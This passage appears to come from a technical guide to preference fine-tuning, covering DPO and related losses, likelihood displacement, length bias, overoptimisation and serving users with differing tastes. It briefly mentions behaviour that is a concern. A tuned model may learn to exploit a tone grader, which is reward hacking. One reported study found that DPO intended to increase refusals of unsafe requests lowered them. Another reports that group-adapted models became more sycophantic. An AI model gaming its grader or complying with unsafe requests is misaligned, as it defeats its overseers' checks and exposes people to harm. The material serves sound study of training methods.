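Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that DPO seemed to generalise to unfamiliar prompts about as well as PPO, but that this needed more study. Later results are mixed. Mohsin and colleagues' gains carried over to maths datasets they hadn't trained on, but in Razin and colleagues' tests, implicit rewards were unreliable on paraphrased answers.

The bigger risk may be that the model learns the intended behaviour and applies it where nobody wants it. For example, a customer might write to Good Vibes Corp to cancel an order because the person who placed it has died. If the training pairs reward cheerful replies to every question and include no examples of when to stop being cheerful, the model may answer this customer cheerfully too.

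A prompt is useful here because one instruction, such as "If the customer is distressed, be calm and don't use emojis", can cover many situations that no one thought to include in the training file. A tuned model should run with the system message used in training, so the training records should also contain this instruction, along with some pairs in which the calm reply is preferred.

### Four methods on one task

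An insurer might want an assistant to answer questions about claims. The assistant must be polite, cite the right policy clause and never promise payment. If a customer asks whether the insurer will pay for a carpet ruined by a burst pipe, a good reply might be: "I'm sorry about your carpet. Clause 4.2 covers sudden leaks. A claims handler will review the details and decide."

| | Polite | Cites the right clause | Never promises payment |
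|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Often enough by itself | Works if the prompt includes the policy text | Makes promises rarer |
| SFT | Learns from polite examples | Learns the citation format, but may memorise clauses that later change | Learns the usual careful wording, but sees no examples of what to avoid |
| DPO | Good if staff can recognise the right tone but not describe it | Can learn to prefer correct citations, but may learn other differences instead | Learns from direct contrasts between careful replies and promises |
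| RFT | Needs a grader for tone, which the model may learn to exploit | A good fit, because a program can compare the clause with an answer key | A grader can penalise promises, if it recognises them |

None of the four guarantees the last requirement, so the insurer needs the software controls as well.

Microsoft advises using RFT for tasks where experts would agree on the correct answer and lucky guesses are unlikely. If the model had to choose which of 200 clauses to cite, a random guess would be right 0.5% of the time. With only five clauses, it would be right 20% of the time, and RFT would often reward citations the model had chosen for no good reason.

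If the insurer uses DPO, it shouldn't judge the pairs on politeness alone. In *FLAME* (2024), a model trained with DPO on pairs chosen for following instructions beat the SFT version 73% of the time, but its answers were longer and contained more factual errors. Adding pairs chosen for factual accuracy improved both instruction following and accuracy. The insurer could include pairs in which both replies are polite but only one cites the right clause, and others in which both cite it but one promises payment.

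Microsoft recommends SFT as the starting point for most fine-tuning projects. Before any training, the insurer should write a careful prompt, add retrieval of the policy text, and measure each requirement separately on real questions. If the assistant is already polite but cites the wrong clause in 8% of replies, better retrieval or RFT would help more than preference pairs about tone.

### Does a good prompt make tuning unnecessary?

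OpenAI said it was closing its fine-tuning service partly because newer models follow instructions better. In several 2026 studies, tuned models often outperformed prompted newer models, despite being far smaller.

*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, IBM, 2026) examines when an assistant should ask the user to clarify a question. The researchers trained a LoRA for a model with 3 billion weights on 3,509 examples and tested it on 383 others. Some test questions looked ambiguous on their own but were clear from the earlier conversation.

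| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Clear questions that look ambiguous | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, tuned | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, prompted | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 73.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer than GPT-4o but did worse overall. It recognised nearly all the ambiguous questions but also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. The tuned model had learned when these annotators thought a question needed clarification. Their judgements are partly a matter of convention, since two annotators disagreed about 4 of the 20 questions they both labelled in the "look ambiguous" category. A company with its own conventions may find examples more effective than a written rule.

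*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) found a similar advantage in relation extraction, the task of finding statements such as "X works for Y" in a text. A tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights had an average F1 score of 0.82 without any examples in its prompt, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a tuned Llama 3.1 8B roughly matched a prompted GPT-5-mini at scoring essays.

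*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) found the opposite when it tested models on interviews with applicants to healthcare courses. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human experts and 1 is perfect agreement, a large prompted model scored 0.62 and the best tuned models scored about 0.32.

The prompting took a lot of work. On one interview question, a simple prompt scored 0.22. Adding a weak, a medium and a strong example answer raised this to 0.36, and cleaning up the transcript and scoring each criterion with a separate prompt raised it to 0.53. In the relation extraction study, GPT-5.4 and Claude received no examples, and in the clarification study, the prompted models had written rules but no task-specific training. More elaborate prompts might have reduced the tuned models' lead in both studies.

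All of these tasks also have a label to match, and the tuned models learned from labelled examples rather than preference pairs. The results are good evidence that training is still useful, but they provide little information about DPO for tone. The closest evidence is Maiya and colleagues' finding that trained personas were harder to break than prompted ones. A customer in the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* likewise reports that a prompt and retrieval weren't enough to give a character a consistent personality. This is only one person's experience, and the tuned model was based on GPT-4.1, so a newer model might do better with the same prompt.

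Cost can also favour tuning, but only at high volumes. Suppose training lets a company remove 1,500 tokens of instructions and examples from every prompt, and its assistant writes 100,000 replies a month. That saves 150 million tokens a month, or $150 at an assumed price of $1 per million. If the platform charges by the hour to host the tuned model, this saving covers a rate of up to about 21 cents an hour. The case for tuning is much stronger if a small tuned model can replace a large prompted one, because each reply then takes less computation and usually arrives sooner.

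## What unwanted changes can the training cause?

DPO can make the preferred answers in the training file less likely, lengthen replies, reduce their variety, and make the model worse if training runs too long. The training loss can keep falling while this happens, because it depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. Researchers have proposed many changes to the loss to prevent these problems, but none has consistently beaten ordinary DPO in controlled comparisons.

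### When preferred answers become less likely

Suppose a pair goes through the following change at β = 0.1.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −20 | −18 |
| Log-probability after training | −22 | −27 |
| Change | −2 | −9 |
| Implicit reward | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The margin has grown from 0 to 0.7, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.403. The preferred answer is now about 148 times as likely as the rejected one, whereas before training it was 7.4 times less likely. But it is also about seven times less likely than it was before training. This drop in the preferred answer's probability, even as its lead over the rejected one grows, is called likelihood displacement.

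The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so other answers must have gained what these two lost. The two exact texts started with a combined probability of only about 17 in a billion, so their loss alone hardly matters. But the same weights also produce many similar answers, which can become less likely too. Whether this is harmful depends on what the model writes instead.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

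In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used one-token answers so that they could easily track where the displaced probability went. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement. After SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of answers. The table shows how far the preferred answer's probability fell during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

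| Model | Preferred and rejected answers | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

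The change in the first row is harmless because a lower-case "yes" means the same thing. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made the opposite answer more likely.

This can happen because DPO pushes the model's internal representation along the difference between the two tokens' lists of numbers. Suppose one entry in each list measures agreement, with values of 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Subtracting the value for "Never" from the value for "No" gives +1, which points towards agreement.

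| | Agreement entry | Before | After a shift of 1 in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | −2 | 85% | 23.5% |
| "Never" (rejected) | −3 | 10% | 1% |
| "Yes" | 2 | 5% | 75.5% |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained far more than either. If the pair had been "Yes" preferred to "No", the difference would have been +4, and the same kind of shift would have favoured the intended answer.

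For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. Write H(w) for the sum of the model's internal representations at each token of the preferred answer, and H(l) for the same sum over the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is:

CHES = H(w) · H(l) − H(w) · H(w)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, if H(w) is (2, 1) and H(l) is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If H(l) is (−1, 2), the score is 0 − 5 = −5. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, which should cause more displacement.

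To test this, the researchers selected groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores and ran DPO on each group. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. Pairs whose answers share most of their wording are therefore not necessarily a problem, and the earlier advice to keep irrelevant differences out of the pairs still applies.

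High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, so the pairs most at risk in the rebuilt Good Vibes Corp file are probably those with a short, warm preferred answer and a long, curt rejected one. The company needs these pairs to separate warmth from length, so it should keep them but monitor their log-probabilities.

### How training a model to refuse reduced its refusals

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two models already trained as assistants, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

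DPO on these pairs was meant to raise refusal rates but lowered them. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out of training.

The assistants already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. As with "No" and "Never", training on these pairs made one refusal more likely relative to the other, while compliant answers gained probability. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

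Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall in the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rate dropped again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. These results are good evidence that removing ambiguous pairs can be worthwhile even when it discards most of the data, at least when most pairs have two answers of the same kind.

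Customers who tune closed models can't calculate CHES scores, because they can't see the model's internal representations. They can still read the pairs and remove those in which both answers do the same thing. For Good Vibes Corp, a pair of warm answers, one slightly warmer than the other, would be a good candidate for removal.

### Is displacement always harmful?

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general assistants, which suggests that displacement is often harmless. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) argue that some displacement is to be expected.

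The argument applies to models that have already had SFT on the preferred answers, so the reference model's answers resemble them. Suppose the reference model gives each of two good answers 50% of the time, and training changes this to 80% and 20%. The log-probabilities change by +0.47 and −0.92, an average of −0.22. The average change over the reference model's own answers equals minus a KL divergence, so any change to the answer probabilities makes it negative.

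In one set of experiments, the quality of the model's answers first rose and then declined as the preferred answers lost probability. A small fall in that probability is therefore no reason to stop a training job, but after a large fall it is worth reading the model's replies.

Researchers in 2026 still treat displacement as unsolved. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero, and looks for alternatives to the KL divergence that would prevent this. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes squeezing, in which the lost probability goes to outputs that already had high probability. In a company's assistant, this might make old stock phrases more common. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) again connects displacement with pairs whose preference is weak or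 ambiguous.

### Longer answers

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on two datasets in which the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in a dialogue dataset, and 37.9 against 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than those in the training data. Lower values of β produced longer answers.

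The implicit reward sums the changes in log-probability over all of an answer's tokens, so a longer answer gives training more tokens with which to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Raising each token's log-probability by 0.05 adds 3.5 to the sum for a 70-token answer but only 0.5 for a 10-token one.

Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward, which changes the loss to:

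loss = −log σ( margin + α × (tokens in w − tokens in l) )

α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.01, the preferred answer has 70 tokens and the rejected one has 10. The extra term is 0.01 × (70 − 10) = 0.6, so training starts from a predicted preference of 65% instead of 50%, and the pair's weight in the first update falls from 0.50 to 0.35. If the shorter answer were preferred, the weight would rise to 0.65. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer answer is preferred and more from pairs in which it is rejected.

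The penalty brought answer lengths much closer to those of the SFT model, without significantly changing how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. This is encouraging because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Among models that wrote answers of similar length, the penalised ones had win rates about 15% to 20% higher than ordinary DPO at β = 0.5. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another change to the loss made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance.

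### Getting worse with more training

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three loss functions, including DPO and IPO. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against human-written ones. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. This decline is called overoptimisation, and it also occurs when RLHF trains a model too hard to score highly on its reward model.

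At settings that allowed more drift, the models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated first.

A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the win rates well:

R = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. If a were twice b, quality would peak at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and return to its starting level at about 55.

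A quarter of a pass through this dataset is more than 10,000 pairs, so the finding doesn't mean that Good Vibes Corp should stop after 100 pairs. A more useful lesson is that the usual training metrics, DPO loss and preference accuracy, didn't identify the best model. Among models of the same size, neither was clearly related to win rate.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) also found that a model's win rate could fall while its loss on test pairs was still improving. Together's automatic stop, which is based on validation loss, could therefore end training too late. Comparing replies from several checkpoints is safer, although checkpoints saved only after each full pass through the data can miss an earlier peak in win rate.

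### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues also measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This is stricter than the preference accuracy that platforms report, which counts a pair as correct if training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if it is still lower.

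On common preference datasets, most of the open models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60%. For example, Zephyr 7B, a model trained with DPO, ranked only 42% of pairs correctly on one dataset. Averaging log-probabilities over each answer's tokens raised this to 54%. A model that had reached the ideal solution would typically have scored 98% or 99%.

The researchers then trained three models with DPO themselves. When the validation loss was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order. Their explanation is that the further behind the preferred answer starts, the lower the loss must fall to correct the pair. If the rejected answer's log-probability starts c higher, the pair's loss must fall to −log σ(βc) or below.

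| Rejected answer's initial lead, c | Loss needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

A lead of 50 is quite possible if the preferred answer is much longer, because every extra token lowers its log-probability.

Low ranking accuracy is less serious than it sounds, because a model writing a reply doesn't choose between the two texts in a preference pair, and a short, bland answer can be more probable than any particular good one. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It rose along with win rate early in training, but kept rising later while win rate fell.

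### Less variety

DPO's objective causes some loss of variety. Suppose a model uses a casual greeting half the time and a formal one half the time, and 60% of people prefer the casual one. At β = 0.1, a model that fit the objective perfectly would use the casual greeting 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer the formal one would almost never see it. At β = 1, it would use the casual greeting 60% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi describe the extreme case, called preference collapse, in which training without any penalty for drift leaves only the highest-scoring answer.

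Some related losses can cause a much worse failure. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama 2 7B to rank lists of four responses about driving. The loss averaged each response's log-probability over its tokens and had no reference model. The tuned model picked the best response in 99.5% of new lists. But when it generated text, 96% of its samples broke down, mostly by repeating the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed similarly.

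The cause was a shift in the internal representation that was nearly the same for preferred and rejected responses. It lowered the log-probabilities of both by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by less than 3. The ranking loss therefore hardly changed, even though the shift made one token more likely than every normal word. Adding the same shift to an untrained model also made it collapse, but random shifts of the same size did not.

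The researchers compared several losses on UltraFeedback pairs. The third column shows roughly how large the gap per token must be before each loss has almost no further effect on training. The last column shows how often a reward model preferred the tuned model's answers to the starting model's.

| Loss | Training length | Gap demanded per token | Broken samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
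| DPO, β = 0.1 | Standard | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Three times as long | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model, β = 0.12 | Standard | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO from a base model | Standard | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO from a base model, all weights trained | Three times as long | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO from an SFT model | Standard | 3.0 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO from an SFT model | Three times as long | 3.0 | 0% | 34% |

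Ordinary DPO avoided the collapse because it adds up the gap over the whole answer. At β = 0.1, a total gap of 50 almost stops the push to widen it further. Over 182 tokens, the average answer length here, that is only about 0.3 per token. The reference model made little difference.

This is reassuring for customers who use standard DPO. It also shows that ranking metrics can be misleading, since across 17 runs on this data, the models that ranked new pairs most accurately tended to write the worst answers.

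### Why β may not hold the model back

In principle, β limits all of these changes by limiting drift. As explained earlier, though, this fails when every label is certain. Chen and colleagues give a formula that shows why. If a share p of people prefer w to l, the ideal model multiplies the starting odds of w against l by:

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

| Share who prefer w | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
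|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 90% | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

When preferences are unanimous, the factor is infinite for every value of β. Chen and colleagues note that one person's vote shouldn't count as certainty, but training on a file with one label per pair treats it that way.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), described earlier, avoids this by giving the change in the gap a fixed target, which is 5 at β = 0.1. In the example at the start of this section, the gap changed by 7, so the IPO loss is (7 − 5)², or 4, and training would try to narrow the gap again. DPO would keep widening it. (Some versions of IPO set the target at 1/β, which would be 10 here, so the same β can mean different things.)

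In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, IPO drifted less than DPO at the same β and was less prone to overoptimisation. The largest model trained with IPO showed almost no decline. But IPO's loss depends only on the gap, so it can't prevent displacement. If the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected one's by 10, the loss would be zero. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too.

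### Remedies that change the loss

The table shows the main alternatives and the settings that turn them on at Together AI and Fireworks AI. Δw and Δl are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since the start of training, and n(w) and n(l) are the answers' lengths in tokens.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ( β(Δw − Δl) ) | The default on both |
| SFT term (RPO) | DPO loss − α log π(w) | Together: `rpo_alpha` |
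| Length normalisation | −log σ( β(Δw/n(w) − Δl/n(l)) ) | Together: `dpo_normalize_logratios_by_length` |
| SimPO | −log σ( β log π(w)/n(w) − β log π(l)/n(l) − γ ) | Together: `simpo_gamma` |
| ORPO | −log π(w) − λ log σ( log odds(w) − log odds(l) ) | Fireworks: `--loss-method ORPO` and `--orpo-lambda` |
| IPO | (Δw − Δl − 1/(2β))² | Not listed by either |
| Length penalty | −log σ( β(Δw − Δl) + α(n(w) − n(l)) ) | Not listed by either |

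An SFT term is the most direct remedy for displacement because it penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability. (RPO here means DPO with this added term, not the reward-aware method of the same name in the When2Call experiments.) In the opening example, the DPO part of the loss fell by 0.29, while the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 2. The total loss would have risen if α, the weight on the SFT term, had been above about 0.145. If the platform averages the SFT term over tokens, α has to be 20 times as large for a 20-token answer.

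In Li and colleagues' driving experiments, with training three times as long as standard, the SFT term reduced the share of broken samples to 2%, but a single rare token still gained 71% of the probability that other tokens had lost.

Length normalisation stops a long answer from gaining an advantage just by having more tokens, but it also weakens the effect of β. At Together's default β of 0.1, it would require a gap of about 50 per token, more than the 42 in the run with a similar loss where 99% of samples broke down. A job with a few hundred pairs may end long before this matters, but a customer who turns on length normalisation should probably also raise β.

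SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, requires the preferred answer to score higher by a margin, and uses no reference model. If the preferred answer averages −0.5 per token and the rejected one −1, then at β = 2 and γ = 1 the expression inside the sigmoid is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. The loss is therefore still 0.693, even though the preferred answer already has a much higher average. SimPO's official recipe uses these values of β and γ, but this β is far above Together's advised range of 0.05 to 0.9. A customer who sets only `simpo_gamma` would leave β at 0.1 and run a very different method.

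Together also has a `dpo_reference_free` setting, which removes the reference model without adding SimPO's margin. The loss then compares the answers' probabilities directly, without measuring how far they have moved from the starting model's.

ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one job, also without a reference model. Its formula uses the odds p/(1 − p), where p is an answer's typical probability per token. If p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, and the preference part of the loss is 0.22 before multiplying by λ. The SFT part directly raises the preferred answer's probability, so ORPO should be less prone to displacement than DPO.

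### Do the alternatives beat DPO?

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report good results for it. For example, *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports better results than SimPO, even after several rounds of tuning SimPO's settings. New losses do less well in comparisons that give every method the same model and data.

One such study, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026; a different Li from the author of the vocabulary collapse study), trained Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems from GSM8K. It ran DPO and 19 alternatives five times each on the version with 1.5 billion weights. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, averaging 38.2% against DPO's 49.8%. ORPO (53.9%) and IPO (52.4%) scored higher than DPO, but not significantly.

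The rankings also changed with model size.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.5% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 52.2% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 81.4% | 85.8% |

SimPO went from worst to best, partly because the largest model learned to format its answers exactly as the test required. At 1.5 billion weights, models tuned with different methods had average scores within half a point of one another on general benchmarks.

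The alternatives may still improve on DPO. DPO's own results varied so much between runs that the strict statistical test could easily have missed a real improvement of 2 or 3 points. Li also didn't tune each method, and ran SimPO at β = 0.1 rather than the official 2. ORPO's lead over DPO at 1.5 billion weights may be real, since SFT alone also beat DPO at that size and ORPO includes an SFT term.

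A smaller comparison tested writing rather than maths, so it is closer to most customers' needs. In preliminary tests on two Amazon review-writing tasks, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO, KTO, ORPO and another alternative did not consistently beat DPO, and were sometimes noticeably worse. The scores mostly measure overlap with a real review, which is a rough guide to quality.

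It therefore makes sense to start with ordinary DPO and change the loss only to fix a problem seen in the replies or the log-probabilities. If the preferred answers are losing a lot of probability and the replies are getting worse, adding an SFT term is a reasonable first change. If the replies are too long, rebalancing the pairs by length is probably a better first step, and it works on every platform.

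## Can one tuned model serve people who disagree?

A tuned model gives the same mix of answers to everyone who sends it the same prompt, so it can serve people who disagree only if some compromise suits them or the prompt includes information about the person asking. DPO doesn't optimise for the compromise that people would value most on average. Some groups also have preferences that no set of scores can represent.

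### What happens to a 60/40 split

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, as in the earlier greeting example, and a company trains a model on all 100 labels. The Bradley–Terry score gap that fits these labels is log(60/40), or 0.405. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the ideal model depends on β as shown below. The last column assumes that users split the same way as the raters.

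| β | Users who get A | Users who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 59.7% |

β therefore also decides how much of the minority's taste survives. Preserving that taste makes the model more varied without making it more popular, because the model can't tell who is asking. At β = 1, it gives B to 40% of users, but most of those users prefer A. A model that knew each user's preference could satisfy everyone.

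If the company instead takes a majority vote before writing the file, every label favours A. The file then omits the 40 votes for B, so no value of β can recover them.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Three raters are enough to produce majority preferences that no scores can fit. Suppose one ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. As *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains, no reward model can capture such a cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B than C, and C than A.

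Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) calculate in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a two-to-one win implies a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle should add up to 2.08. But the gaps around a cycle of any three scores always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score. Each answer wins as often as it loses, so the updates from the different pairs cancel out and DPO learns nothing, however many such pairs the file contains.

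The triangle-curl described earlier is the average of the squares of these sums. Wills and colleagues prove that if a model can represent any scores, its best loss exceeds the theoretical minimum by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If A, B and C are equally common, the triangle-curl is 0.96, so the limit is 0.040. The actual excess is 0.038. (As in the paper, these figures include random draws that pair an answer with itself.) A company can't yet check its own file for the problem, because Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from data to future work.

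A more detailed internal representation can make cycles more of a problem. If a model can't distinguish A from C, it has to score them equally, so the cycle doesn't show up. Distinguishing more answers lets a model fit more individual preferences, but it also reveals more cycles. When Dong and colleagues tested this on datasets that included ratings of jokes and sushi, the overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

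### When the reasons aren't in the data

Raters often disagree for reasons that the training file doesn't record. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. In their example, a company asks users of a college admissions assistant whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. If 80% of the users are well off and find the information slightly annoying, while the other 20% need it to work out how to afford college, the assistant learns to leave it out, because the votes record what each user prefers but not how much it matters to them.

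Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit rewards follow the same order. Its example has three equally common kinds of reader, who value summaries of different lengths as shown below. To keep the Borda counts simple, assume that readers always choose the summary they value more and pick at random if they value two equally.

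| Summary | Readers who want long | Readers who want short | Readers who lean towards medium | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |

DPO would favour the medium summary even though it has the lowest average value. If readers instead choose with the randomness that Bradley–Terry assumes, its lead shrinks to 50.3% against 49.8%, so how much this matters depends on how decisive readers are.

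The Borda count also depends on which answers the company compared. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two kinds of user disagree about two answers, and a third answer makes up 2% of those sampled for comparison. Raising its share to 4% changes which of the first two answers DPO favours, even with unlimited data. A company that adds pairs in a third style could therefore change which of its two existing styles DPO favours. Among 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, changing the mix of alternatives could reorder the options in 306 and change the top option in 136.

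### What unanimous labels reveal

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average value. They solve this by having every kind of rater label every pair and training only on the pairs where all the raters agree.

Unanimous votes carry information about how strongly people feel, so this keeps some of the disagreement it seems to throw away. Suppose the three kinds of reader choose between the long and medium summaries according to the Bradley–Terry model, which makes their choices partly random. All three choose long 6.9% of the time and medium 2.5% of the time. Long wins more often because the readers who want it almost always choose it, and the others sometimes do by chance. The unanimous votes therefore favour the long summary, which has the higher average value.

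The drawback is that about 91% of the labelled pairs go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three kinds of user, any loss of this type that reliably finds the best model has to ignore pairs that people disagree on.

The loss for the unanimous pairs is ordinary DPO with β multiplied by the number of kinds of user. A customer with three equally common kinds of user could therefore try this on a hosted platform by keeping only the unanimous pairs in the training file and raising β from 0.1 to 0.3.

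In a test on Llama 3 8B with three simulated kinds of user, DPO ranked 67.4% of test pairs in line with average value when each label came from a random kind of user, and 71.7% when all three kinds agreed on each label. Requiring agreement would lose data with real raters, but here the researchers kept every pair by redrawing the simulated votes until they were unanimous. A separate reward model did much better, at 89.6% with labels from random kinds of user and 93.9% with unanimous labels.

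### Four ways to serve different people

| Approach | What it needs | Possible on a hosted platform? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate adapter for each group | Pairs from each group, and a way to tell which group a user belongs to | Yes, with one job per group |
| A description of the user in the prompt | Some knowledge of each user's tastes | Yes, with or without tuning |
| Nash learning, which aims for a good win rate against every alternative | Win rates between answers, and a different training method | Not as a ready-made job |
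| A loss that protects the worst-off group | A record of each rater's groups, and a different loss | Not as a ready-made job |

The last two might be possible on services that let customers write their own training loop.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested separate adapters for 13 US demographic groups on four models, using preference pairs based on Pew survey answers. The table shows how often a model favoured a group's most common opinion on questions where the groups disagreed.

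| Method | Model adapted to that group | Model adapted to another group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One-line persona in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

DPO made the models more specific to their own groups, although they still matched the group's most common opinion less than half the time. The comparison with prompting is lopsided, because the prompt contained only a label such as "Republican", while DPO had at least 13,500 pairs per group. All the groups benefited, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew, clearly so for politics, gender and marital status. Separate adapters also still pool the people within each group. Each adapter learned its group's most common answers, so a Democrat who disagrees with most Democrats may be no better off.

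A prompt can be more specific than a group label. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that if Gemini 2.5 Pro were given up to four plain-language instructions per user, such as to be concise or use tables, its answers would beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time. One user's instructions don't help other users on average. These figures are predictions from estimates of users' tastes, and the win rate falls to 61% if links in the answers are assumed to have no value.

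Real people were less impressed by prompting in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two years after giving those preferences, 530 of the same people talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- the original model
- a model trained with DPO on everyone's preferences
- a model trained with a version of DPO that also learns a short code for each user
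- an untuned model with a description of the user in its prompt

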